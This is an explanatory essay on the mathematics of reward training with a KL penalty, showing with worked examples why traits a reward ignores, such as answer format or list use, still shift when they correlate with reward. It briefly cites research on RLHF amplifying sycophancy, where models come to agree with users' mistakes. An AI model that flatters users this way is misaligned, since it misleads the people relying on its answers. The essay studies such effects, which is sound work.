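# Why behaviour that a reward ignores still changes when it goes together with rewarded behaviour

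## How training with a reward and a KL penalty reweights a model's answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more common. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training changes the answers in ways that earn reward, as intended, but it can also change them in ways that don't affect the reward.

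In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with worked solutions in several recognisable formats, then gave them reward training on grade-school word problems. In the format of the TinyGSM dataset, every solution is a short Python function that has the same name and ends by returning the result. In the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset, the code sits between special tags. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. When an answer consisted of code, the researchers ran it and checked the resulting number, so the scoring itself favoured neither format. One model with 150 million parameters began by writing 28% of its answers in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Within one pass over the training problems, it was writing mostly TinyGSM functions.

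Nobody had rewarded the model for writing Python functions. There is an exact formula for what this kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly, and it helps explain how the format could change anyway.

### Answers, rewards and the reference model

A language model that picks its words with some randomness will give many different answers to the same prompt, some often and some rarely. The formula represents the model as a probability distribution over these answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to prompt x with the complete answer y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat language models this way, as distributions over whole texts, and set aside that real models write one small piece of text at a time. Papers also call π a *policy*, the usual reinforcement learning term for a rule that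 chooses actions.

The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model before reward training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline for learning from human preferences, in which developers have already fine-tuned this model on examples of good answers. Zhao and colleagues skipped that step and started from the pretrained model.

The reward r(x,y) is a single number for each answer, and it usually comes from a reward model or a fixed check. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and it learns scores that fit those choices. The most common method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed check,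 such as whether the answer matches the known one. The word-problem experiment used a verifiable reward.

### Measuring distance from the reference model

The penalty needs a measure of how far a model has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers that the new model gives.

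Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. The reference model gives the correct one 40% of the time and the new model gives it 80% of the time. The correct answer has become twice as likely and the wrong one a third as likely, so the divergence is 0.8 · log 2 + 0.2 · log(1/3) ≈ 0.335, using natural logarithms. If the model had not changed, both ratios would be 1 and the divergence would be 0, but any change in the probabilities makes it positive. Swapping the two models gives a different number (0.382 here), so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite whenever the new model gives an answer that the reference model would never give.

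The KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the reference model, and there are two reasons to want this. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model trained purely to maximise reward should end up producing only the highest-scoring text, or the few texts that tie for the top. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add a reason specific to reward models, which is that their scores are reliable only on answers similar to those they were trained on, and a model that moves far from the reference no longer produces such answers.

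### The objective and its exact solution

Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise, for each prompt,

E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The coefficient β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The solution takes only a few lines to derive. Write t = 1/β and define a candidate, the *tilted policy*:

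π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x,y))

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through this candidate:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now put this into the objective in place of r. The average of the first part and the KL penalty both contain log π_ref, and those terms cancel. What remains is

E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

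The term β · log Z(x) does not depend on π. The other term subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, β · log Z(x), only at π = π*. The derivation needs no calculus and requires only that Z(x) be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z(x) is always finite when the set of answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit.

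We can check this on the two-answer example, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong one, and β ≈ 0.558, so that exp(t) = 6. The tilt multiplies the correct answer's probability of 0.4 by 6 and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.6. The resulting 2.4 and 0.6 add up to Z = 3, and dividing by Z gives 80% and 20%.

| Model | Correct answers | KL to the reference model | Value of the objective |
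|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 0 | 0.400 |
| Tilted policy | 80% | 0.335 | 0.613 |
| Always correct | 100% | 0.916 | 0.489 |

The model that is always correct gets more reward than the tilted policy, but its KL penalty is larger by more than the extra reward. The tilted policy's reward minus its penalty is therefore higher, at 0.613, which equals β · log 3, as derived.

The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to Dymetman, control theorists derived the same form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. This interpretation fits the mathematics well because the tilt can only redistribute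 probability among answers the reference model could already give, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

### What Z(x) and the tilt strength do

Z(x) looks like the complicated part of the formula and is the least interesting. It is the average of exp(t · r) over the reference model's answers, and its job is to make the new probabilities add up to one. Computing it for a real model is expensive, because the sum runs over every possible text. For comparing two answers to the same prompt it doesn't matter, since it divides both:

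π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) · exp( t · (r₁ − r₂) )

The trained model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change the odds, as Rafailov and colleagues also prove.

The *tilt strength*, t, is how strongly the reward reweights the reference model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues use β for the weight on the KL penalty, as above. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the tilt strength, so a large β there corresponds to a small β in the other two papers. Values of t from different experiments are also hard to compare without knowing the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling t.

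When t is close to zero, the penalty dominates and the model stays close to the reference model. Each answer's probability is then multiplied by roughly 1 + t · (r − r̄), where r̄ is the reference model's average reward on that prompt. In the two-answer example, t = 0.1 raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 42%, and t = 5 raises it to 99%.

As t grows without limit, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward. This resembles the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, but with a difference that matters when many answers tie. With no penalty, every way of dividing the probability among the tied answers earns the same reward, including giving everything to one of them, whereas the tilted policy always divides it in the reference model's proportions, however large t becomes. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the limit is the reference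 model with its wrong answers removed.

The settings researchers choose can be fairly strong. Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this formula and set β to 0.1 by default, or t = 10, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. For summarising forum posts they used β = 0.5, or t = 2, which makes the factor about 7.

### Splitting an answer into what the reward scores and what it ignores

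So far, we have treated each answer as a single object with a single reward. To return to the puzzle of the Python functions, we need to split each answer into two parts.

The *rewarded feature*, F, is the part of an answer that determines its reward. With a checker for word problems, F is whether the final number is right. A *reward-ignored variable*, N, is a property of the answer that does not affect the reward once F is fixed. The format of the solution is an example, because once you know whether the number is right, knowing that the answer is a Python function doesn't help you predict its score.

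Suppose a reference model, with invented numbers, answers a word problem as follows.

| | Python function | Prose | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong number | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All answers | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The bottom row shows the *marginal* of N, which is how often each format occurs among all answers, right or wrong. Here, each format occurs half the time. The *conditional distribution* of N is how often each format occurs among answers with the same value of F. Functions make up 30 of the 40 correct answers (75%) and 20 of the 60 wrong ones (33%). The marginal share of functions is the average of these two percentages, weighted by how common correct and wrong answers are: 0.4 · 75% + 0.6 · 33% = 50%.

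The columns of the same table show why a variable the checker ignores, such as format, can still go together with reward. Functions are correct 60% of the time and prose answers 20% of the time, so the average reward for functions is three times as high. The tilt multiplies both entries in a row by the same factor, so the share of functions stays the same among correct answers and among incorrect ones, but the overall share can change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) likewise states that two individual answers that are equally correct keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

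Whether a property counts as F or N depends on the reward. If a checker also required prose, format would be part of F. With a verifiable reward, one can tell which properties count by reading the check. This is much harder with a reward model, because it may have learned from its training comparisons to favour a certain length, tone or layout, so a property that looks ignored may be raising the score.

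### Training algorithms only approximate the formula

The formula describes the model that training aims for but doesn't specify how to reach it. The research discussed here mostly uses two algorithms for this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples answers from the current model and shifts the model towards those that scored better than expected, while limiting how much the model can change at each step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others in its group.

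Training does not reach the tilted policy exactly. Shapira and colleagues say that algorithms like PPO are designed to approximate it, provided that training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Korbak and colleagues warn that the exact optimum may lie outside what a given network can represent. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that treating a trained model as an exact tilt is a simplifying assumption. Developers also drop the explicit KL penalty in some runs and seldom train to convergence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model of such runs, because training begins at the reference model and usually stops before the model has moved far from it.

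## Why the conditional distribution stays and the marginal moves

Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Lists appear in 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones, or 46% of all answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, regardless of layout. Correctness is therefore the rewarded feature F, and the presence of a list is the reward-ignored variable N. Let the tilt strength t be log 9, or about 2.2, so that exp(t) = 9.

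To get the tilted policy, we multiply the share of each kind of correct answer by 9, leave the shares of incorrect answers unchanged, and divide every share by the new total, Z = 4.2.

| Kind of answer | Reference model | Share times exp(t·r) | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, list | 28% | 2.52 | 60.0% |
| Correct, no list | 12% | 1.08 | 25.7% |
| Incorrect, list | 18% | 0.18 | 4.3% |
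| Incorrect, no list | 42% | 0.42 | 10.0% |
| All answers | 100% | 4.20 | 100% |

Correct answers rise from 40% to 85.7% of all answers, as intended. Lists rise too, from 46% to 64.3%, although the reward ignores whether an answer is a list. But lists still make up 70% of the correct answers (60.0 out of 85.7) and 30% of the incorrect ones (4.3 out of 14.3), exactly as before.

### Why the conditional distribution stays

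The proof is short. Fix a prompt, and write π_ref(n,f) for the total probability of all reference answers with N = n and F = f. These answers all have the same reward, r(f), so the tilt multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor:

π*(n,f) = π_ref(n,f) · exp(t·r(f)) / Z

Adding this up over all values of n gives the new frequency of f:

π*(f) = π_ref(f) · exp(t·r(f)) / Z

A conditional distribution is the first quantity divided by the second. The weight exp(t·r(f)) and the constant Z appear in both, so they cancel:

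π*(n|f) = π*(n,f) / π*(f) = π_ref(n,f) / π_ref(f) = π_ref(n|f)

The argument assumes nothing about N except that the reward does not depend on it once F is fixed. The result therefore holds for layout, tone, language and any other such property, and for all of them jointly. Among correct answers, the tilted policy has the same distribution as the reference model.

The cancellation fails if the reward depends on N. If lists earn a small bonus of 0.1, then at t = log 9 the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by about 1.25 within each group. The share of correct answers with lists rises from 70% to 74%, and the share of incorrect answers with lists rises from 30% to 35%. If these percentages change during real training, either the reward depends on lists or training has departed from the formula.

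Cancelling factors proves the result without really explaining it. The explanation is in the KL penalty, which splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_F‖π_ref,F) + Σ_f π(f) · KL( π(·|f) ‖ π_ref(·|f) )

Here π_F is the distribution of F alone. The first part measures how far the model has changed the frequencies of correct and incorrect answers. The second measures how far it has changed the mix of answers within each group. Reward depends only on how common each value of F is. Changing the mix within a group therefore adds to the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy leaves that mix unchanged.

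### Why the marginal moves

The marginal of N is a weighted average of its conditional frequencies, and the tilt changes only the weights:

π*(n) = Σ_f π*(f) · π_ref(n|f)

In the example this is 0.857 · 70% + 0.143 · 30% = 64.3%. When F has only two values, the shift is the gap between the two conditional frequencies times the change in F. The gap here is 40 points, so each percentage point of extra accuracy raises the frequency of lists by 0.4 points. Accuracy rises by 45.7 points, so the frequency of lists rises by 0.4 · 45.7 = 18.3 points.

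We can also group the answers by N first and ask what average weight each group receives. Substituting the formula for π*(f) into the sum gives

π*(n) = π_ref(n) · E_ref[exp(t·r) | N = n] / Z

Answers with lists have an average weight of 2.70/0.46 = 5.87, because most of them are correct, while those without lists average 1.50/0.54 = 2.78. Dividing by Z = 4.2 gives multipliers of 1.40 and 0.66. The share of answers with lists therefore rises from 46% to 64.3%, and the share without lists falls from 54% to 35.7%.

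Philosophers and statisticians call the weighted average above *Jeffrey's rule*, a method for revising beliefs when new information changes the probabilities of some groups of possibilities without making any of them certain. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, trace it to Richard Jeffrey's 1957 doctoral thesis and find a partial forerunner in 1851 work by William Donkin, an Oxford astronomer. In one of their examples, four suspects are equally likely to be the thief, and two of them are left-handed. Evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 80%. If the evidence bears on nothing else, the left-handed suspects go from 25% to 40% each and the other two fall to 10% each. The odds between the two left-handed suspects don't change.

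For beliefs, someone has to judge whether the evidence bears on nothing else, and Diaconis and Zabell stress that mathematics can't settle this. We don't need to make that judgment for the tilted policy, because the condition follows from the reward depending only on F. Diaconis and Zabell also prove that, among all distributions that give the groups their required new probabilities, the one from Jeffrey's rule has the smallest KL divergence from the original. This matches what we found by splitting the penalty.

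One of their theorems limits what counts as evidence for the formula in a real model. If two distributions give positive probability to the same countable set of outcomes, and we group the outcomes by the ratio of new to old probability, Jeffrey's rule always holds for those groups. Finding *some* grouping of a trained model's answers that leaves the conditional frequencies fixed is therefore no evidence for the formula. The formula makes the stronger prediction that these frequencies stay fixed when we group answers to the same prompt by their reward.

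### The shift as a covariance

Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression for the shift as part of their work on why models come to agree with users' mistakes. They state it for any bounded function g of the answer, which covers every yes-or-no property and every score with upper and lower limits. For our N it reads

E_π*[N] − E_ref[N] = Cov_ref(N, exp(t·r)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The identity follows from the definition of the tilted policy, which gives the new average of N as E_ref[N · exp(t·r)] / Z. Subtracting the old average, written as E_ref[N] · Z / Z, leaves E_ref[N · exp(t·r)] − E_ref[N] · Z in the numerator. Since Z is the average of exp(t·r) under the reference policy, this numerator is the covariance of N and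 exp(t·r).

Let N be 1 if an answer contains a list and 0 otherwise. The average of N · exp(t·r) is 0.28 · 9 + 0.18 · 1 = 2.70, and the product of the averages is 0.46 · 4.2 = 1.932. The covariance is the difference, 0.768. Dividing it by 4.2 gives 0.183, the same shift of 18.3 points.

The identity applies to one prompt at a time. For a whole set of prompts, Shapira and colleagues average the shifts, each computed with that prompt's own covariance and Z. Pooling all the answers and computing one covariance can give a different result, because prompts differ in how easy they are and how much they call for lists.

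When N has two values, the identity takes a form that makes its parts easier to see:

π*(N = 1) − π_ref(N = 1) = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of reference answers with the property, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. With p = 0.46 and the average weights from above, the shift is 0.46 · 0.54 · (5.87 − 2.78) / 4.2 = 0.183, as before. It has the same sign as m₁ − m₀. The factor p · (1 − p) measures how much the reference model varies in its use of lists, and it is close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never uses one.

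When the reward can only be 0 or 1, we can compare average rewards instead of average weights, and the trait with the higher average reward must increase. The weight is then 1 + (exp(t) − 1) · r, a straight-line function of the reward, so its covariance with N always has the same sign as the covariance of N with the reward. In the list example, the slope exp(t) − 1 is 8 and the covariance of N with the reward is 0.096, so their product is the 0.768 we found above.

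With more than two reward levels, the conclusion can fail. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average weight and reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose a model uses lists half the time. Its prose answers always score 1, while 90% of its lists score 0 and 10% score 3. Lists have the lower average reward, 0.3 against 1, and at t = 0.5 their share falls from 50% to 45%. At t = 2, the exponential gives the lists that score 3 so much weight that the share of lists rises to 85%.

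### Weak tilts and other ways of selecting answers

When t is small, exp(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r and Z is close to 1. The identity then reduces to

E_π*[N] − E_ref[N] ≈ t · Cov_ref(N, r)

This version is best for rough estimates because it needs only the ordinary covariance between the trait and the reward. In the list example, it predicts that lists become 9.6 percentage points more common for each unit of t.

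| Tilt strength t | Correct answers | Lists, exact | Lists, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 42.4% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| log 9 ≈ 2.2 | 85.7% | 64.3% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 69.6% | 94.0% |

The approximation is good up to about t = 1 but useless at t = 5. At t = 10, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, it gives 142% as the share of the model's answers that use lists.

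A related result from Shapira and colleagues explains why the approximation breaks down. At any tilt strength t, the rate at which the average of N changes with t is exactly the covariance of N and r under the policy at that tilt strength. For the lists, this covariance starts at 0.096, reaches 0.1 when half the answers are correct, and falls to 0.049 by t = log 9, because the reward varies less as incorrect answers become rare. The approximation uses the covariance under the reference model, 0.096, at every t.

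The exponential form of the weight affects the size of the shift but not the conditional distribution. Any method that reweights answers by a function of F alone leaves the distribution of N within each group unchanged, because that function cancels just as exp(t·r) did. *Best-of-n* is one such method if it breaks ties at random. Without any training, it draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

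With four draws, at least one answer is correct 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87.0% of the time. Lists appear in 0.870 · 70% + 0.130 · 30% = 64.8% of the answers that best-of-4 keeps, close to their share under the tilt at t = log 9. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance identity for best-of-n, assuming no ties. It replaces the exponential weight with a power of the answer's *reward quantile*, the share of reference answers that score no higher.

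### When the reward and the trait follow bell curves

Reward models usually give scores on a continuous scale, so it helps to have a second example in which F isn't a yes-or-no matter. Suppose that the reward is F itself, and that F and N jointly follow a normal distribution in the reference model, with correlation ρ. Let F have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the bell curve of F by exp(t·f), and completing the square shows what happens:

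exp( −(f − μ)² / 2σ² ) · exp(t·f) ∝ exp( −(f − μ − tσ²)² / 2σ² )

The result is a bell curve of the same width with its centre moved up by tσ², which is tσ standard deviations. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, so KL = (tσ)²/2 and tσ = √(2·KL). This is also the divergence between the two models' distributions over full answers, because the relative probabilities of answers with the same F have not changed.

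Now consider N. In a joint normal distribution, the average of N among answers with a given score rises along a straight line as the score rises. An answer one standard deviation above the mean on F is, on average, ρ standard deviations above the mean on N. This line is part of the conditional distribution of N, so the tilt doesn't move it. The mean of N must therefore shift by

ρ · √(2·KL) standard deviations

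With ρ = 0.3 and a KL divergence of 2 nats (natural-log units), the shift is 0.3 · √4 = 0.6 standard deviations. After training, the average answer would be at about the 73rd percentile of the reference model's answers on that trait. This is a fairly large change for a trait with a modest correlation and no reward of its own.

The formula contains neither t nor the scale of the reward, so researchers can use it to compare experiments that they couldn't compare by t alone. They can estimate the divergence from a sample of the trained model's answers. The shift grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the shift from 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations requires raising the divergence from 2 nats to 8.

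Real rewards and traits are at best roughly normal, but the formula still works well on the list example, where neither variable is close to normal. The correlation between lists and correctness there is 0.39 and the divergence at t = log 9 is 0.448 nats, so the formula predicts a rise of 18.6 points. The true rise is 18.3 points. The formula is somewhat less accurate at t = 5, where it predicts 25.6 points and the true rise is 23.6.

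### The same mathematics in evolutionary biology

Breeders who select animals or plants for one trait routinely find that other traits change too. Biologists knew about this effect long before anyone trained a language model, and they call it a *correlated response to selection*.

George Price worked out a general form of the mathematics and applied it to genetics in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a brief note in *Nature*. In the simplest case, now called the Robertson–Price identity, the change in a trait due to selection equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, *The 'algebra of evolution'*, 2020). Relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the population average.

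If we replace individuals with answers and fitness with exp(t·r), relative fitness becomes exp(t·r)/Z, and the Robertson–Price identity becomes the covariance identity of Shapira and colleagues. Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and offspring. That term is zero here because an answer keeps all its properties when its probability changes.

The geneticist Russell Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, is a counterpart to the bell-curve case. Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and β lists the strength of selection acting directly on each trait. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, uses the equation to split each trait's change into two parts. The direct part is the trait's own genetic variance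 times the selection on it. The indirect part is the sum of its genetic covariances with the other traits, each multiplied by the selection on that other trait.

For a language model, the selection on F is t and the selection on N is zero. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.3 and a tilt strength of 2 give the following:

- change in F = 1 · 2 + 0.3 · 0 = 2
- change in N = 0.3 · 2 + 1 · 0 = 0.6

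The whole change in N is indirect and agrees with the bell-curve formula, since t = 2 corresponds to 2 nats. The comparison with biology isn't perfect. Lande's equation uses genetic covariances because offspring inherit only part of what makes their parents differ. The tilt acts on the answers themselves, so the formula here uses ordinary covariances.

### The result does not depend on what causes what

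The formulas above use only the joint distribution of N and F in the reference model, so they give the same answer whatever the reason lists and correctness go together. Writing out steps as a list may help the model avoid mistakes, so that N causes F. The model may use a list when it has already worked out the answer and has something definite to set out, so that F, or at least the knowledge behind it, causes N. Or neither may affect the other, and the model may have learned both from careful textbooks that happened to use lists. In all three cases, lists rise to 64.3% as long as the reference model's probabilities match the first column of the table, starting with 28% for a correct list.

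The three explanations differ in what would happen if someone forced the reference model to write a list every time. If lists cause correctness, and nothing else links the two, accuracy would rise from 40% to 61%, the share of answers with lists that are correct. If lists and correctness only share a cause, accuracy would stay at 40%. Lists could increase during reward training in any of these cases, so the increase is not evidence that lists help the model reason.

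Biologists face the same limitation. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that an analysis based on the covariance between a trait and fitness cannot separate direct selection on the trait from selection on traits correlated with it. Hajduk and colleagues, for example, followed superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, through the four weeks between leaving the nest and independence, when 40% of the young died. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive, but the researchers found no sign of a genetic link between mass and survival. They concluded that something other than nestling mass probably caused the differences in survival. Whatever the cause, the survivors were heavier on average than the nestlings as a whole.

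The usual way to separate direct from indirect selection comes from Lande and Arnold's *The measurement of selection on correlated characters* (1983), which uses multiple regression to estimate each trait's effect on fitness while holding the other traits constant. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits the paper with inspiring a "cottage industry" of field studies. As Stinchcombe and colleagues point out, the method works only for measured traits. The same problem arises with a reward model, where a trait that seems to affect the reward directly may only be correlated with something unmeasured that does.

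Even a good regression doesn't tell us which traits matter causally. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* discusses a case in which leg length affects an animal's running speed, and running speed affects whether it escapes from predators. Leg length therefore affects survival, but its direct effect comes out as zero once the regression includes running speed. The same would be true of lists that help a model find the right answer. They would raise the model's reward by making it correct more often, but they would still count as reward-ignored, because correct answers with lists get no more reward than correct answers without them.

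## When an ignored variable stays put and how far it can move

Lists became more common in the earlier example because correct answers contained lists more often than incorrect answers did. If both kinds of answer had contained lists equally often, the share of answers with lists would not have changed. With more than two reward levels, that share can change even if lists and reward have zero correlation.

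Grouping the answers by N gave the new frequency of each value as its old frequency times E_ref[exp(t·r) | N = n] / Z. Since Z is the average of these group weights, the frequencies all stay the same exactly when every group has the same average weight:

E_ref[exp(t·r) | N = n] = Z for every n

When the reward is 0 or 1, a group's average weight is 1 + (exp(t) − 1)p, where p is the share of its answers that are correct. The condition then holds when p is the same for every group. In that case N is independent of the reward, and a tilt of any strength leaves its distribution unchanged.

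With more reward levels, the groups' average weights can be equal at one value of t and differ at another. For a bounded reward, they are equal at every t only if N is independent of r. We can show this for a reward with finitely many levels, the highest being r_max. If we divide each group's average weight by exp(t·r_max) and let t grow, the terms for lower rewards go to zero, leaving the share of the group's answers that score r_max. If the average weights are equal at every t, these shares must also be equal. We can then subtract the top level's term from every group's average and repeat the argument for each lower level in turn. Every group therefore has the same distribution of rewards, which means that N is independent of r.

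The same conclusion holds for a bounded reward on a continuous scale. E[exp(t·r)], as a function of t, is the *moment generating function* of the reward. By a standard theorem, this function determines the distribution of any bounded variable.

### Zero correlation is not enough

Suppose a model's answers are equally likely to be poor, middling or excellent, scored F = −1, 0 or 1, and the reward is F. The model writes poor and excellent answers in an assertive tone and hedges middling ones. Let N be 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a hedged one. At t = 2, the tilt has the following effects.

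| Answer | Tone | Reference model | Weight exp(2·r) | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (F = −1) | Assertive | 33.3% | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| Middling (F = 0) | Hedged | 33.3% | 1.00 | 11.7% |
| Excellent (F = 1) | Assertive | 33.3% | 7.39 | 86.7% |

Assertive and hedged answers both have an average reward of 0, so the covariance between tone and reward is zero. The share of assertive answers still rises from 66.7% to 88.3%, because the exponential adds far more weight to the excellent answers than it removes from the poor ones. Assertive answers end up with an average weight of 3.76, compared with 1 for hedged answers.

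The weak-tilt approximation to the shift, t · Cov_ref(N, r), is zero here, which is nearly right when the tilt is weak. At t = 0.1 the share rises by only 0.1 percentage points, because the leading term in the shift is proportional to t² instead of t.

More generally, when two groups have the same average reward, the one with more variable rewards can become more common. If the rewards in both groups follow bell curves with equal means and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first group by exp(t²·(σ₁² − σ₀²)/2). With σ₁ = 1.2 and σ₀ = 1, a style that starts at 50% reaches 71% at t = 2, even though its answers are less consistent and no better on average.

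### Only dependence within a prompt counts

The tilt compares answers to the same prompt, so a correlation that appears only when we pool answers to different prompts has no effect on the optimum.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Possible lengths, equally common | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100 or 200 words | 150 words |
| Hard | 20% | 400 or 600 words | 500 words |

Suppose that for each prompt, the shorter and longer answers are correct equally often. When we pool the answers across prompts, however, correct ones average 214 words and incorrect ones 461, so length and reward are strongly related. Someone who applied the tilt to the whole pool at t = log 9 would predict that the average length falls from 325 words to 234.

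The average length actually stays at 325 words, however strong the tilt. At t = log 9, accuracy rises to 98.8% on the easy prompt and 69.2% on the hard one, but the mix of lengths within each prompt doesn't change. The pooled calculation is wrong because it also shifts weight from the hard prompt to the easy one, and training doesn't change which questions people ask.

The pooled correlation can even have the opposite sign to the change in average length. If 30% of the 600-word answers to the hard prompt were instead correct, and only 10% of the 400-word ones, correct answers pooled over both prompts would still be much shorter on average than incorrect ones, at 223 words against 450. But the tilt at t = log 9 would raise the share of 600-word answers to the hard prompt from 50% to 65%, and the average length over both prompts would rise by 15 words.

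Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for weak tilts. A trait becomes more common at every sufficiently small t if its within-prompt covariance with the reward, averaged over prompts, is positive.

### The ceiling

As t grows, the tilt concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers and keeps their relative proportions from the reference model. The frequency of N therefore approaches its frequency among those answers. In the list example, that frequency is 70%, so the share of lists can rise by at most 24 percentage points from its starting value of 46%.

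For a reward of 0 or 1, the largest possible shift in the behaviour's frequency is the gap between its frequency in correct answers and in wrong ones, times the share of answers that were initially wrong. Here that is 0.4 · 60 = 24 points. With the same gap but a reference model that was already correct 95% of the time, the frequency could shift by at most 2 points in either direction.

Developers could try to get past the ceiling by training in rounds, with each round's result as the next reference model. This doesn't work, because the exponents add:

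π_ref · exp(t₁·r) · exp(t₂·r) = π_ref · exp((t₁ + t₂)·r)

Two rounds therefore have the same optimum as one round with their combined tilt strength. At t = log 9 per round, lists make up 64.3% of answers after the first round, 69.3% after the second and 69.9% after the third.

Even a small reward for a trait raises its ceiling to 100%. If lists earn a bonus of 0.1, for example, the highest-reward answers are all correct lists. The bonus multiplies the odds of a list among correct answers by about 1.25 per round, so lists reach 99% after about 17 rounds. If a trait climbs well past its frequency among the reference model's correct answers, something other than correlation with correctness must therefore have caused some of the rise.

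### Do optimisers push unmentioned variables to extremes?

The ceiling seems to conflict with a well-known warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a response on the website Edge to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable, which he compares to the story of King Midas.

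By contrast, the share of answers with lists stops at 70% because the KL penalty preserves the mix of correct answers. Without the penalty, a system could use lists in all of its correct answers or in none and earn the same reward.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, also questions whether Russell's claim holds in general. It argues that the claim is likely true when optimisation takes the scored variables to values that would not occur naturally, but may not hold when they need only take plausible values. A correct answer to a word problem is plausible in this sense, because the reference model already gives one 40% of the time in its ordinary mix of layouts. Training only has to make such answers more common.

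Russell's claim still holds when higher rewards require ever more extreme values of N. Suppose the reward is the number of correct facts in an answer, with no upper limit, and each fact takes 20 words. Suppose also that the number of facts in the reference model follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 5. The probability of k facts is then proportional to 5^k/k!. The tilt multiplies this by exp(t·k), which gives (5·exp(t))^k/k!, so the result is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5·exp(t).

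| Tilt strength t | Average number of facts | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 words |
| 1 | 13.6 | 272 words |
| 2 | 36.9 | 739 words |
| 3 | 100.4 | 2,009 words |

For a given number of facts, the reward ignores length, and answers still take 20 words per fact. But the average length grows without limit. The shift in the bell-curve example also has no limit, since the mean of N moves by ρ·t·σ standard deviations however large t becomes.

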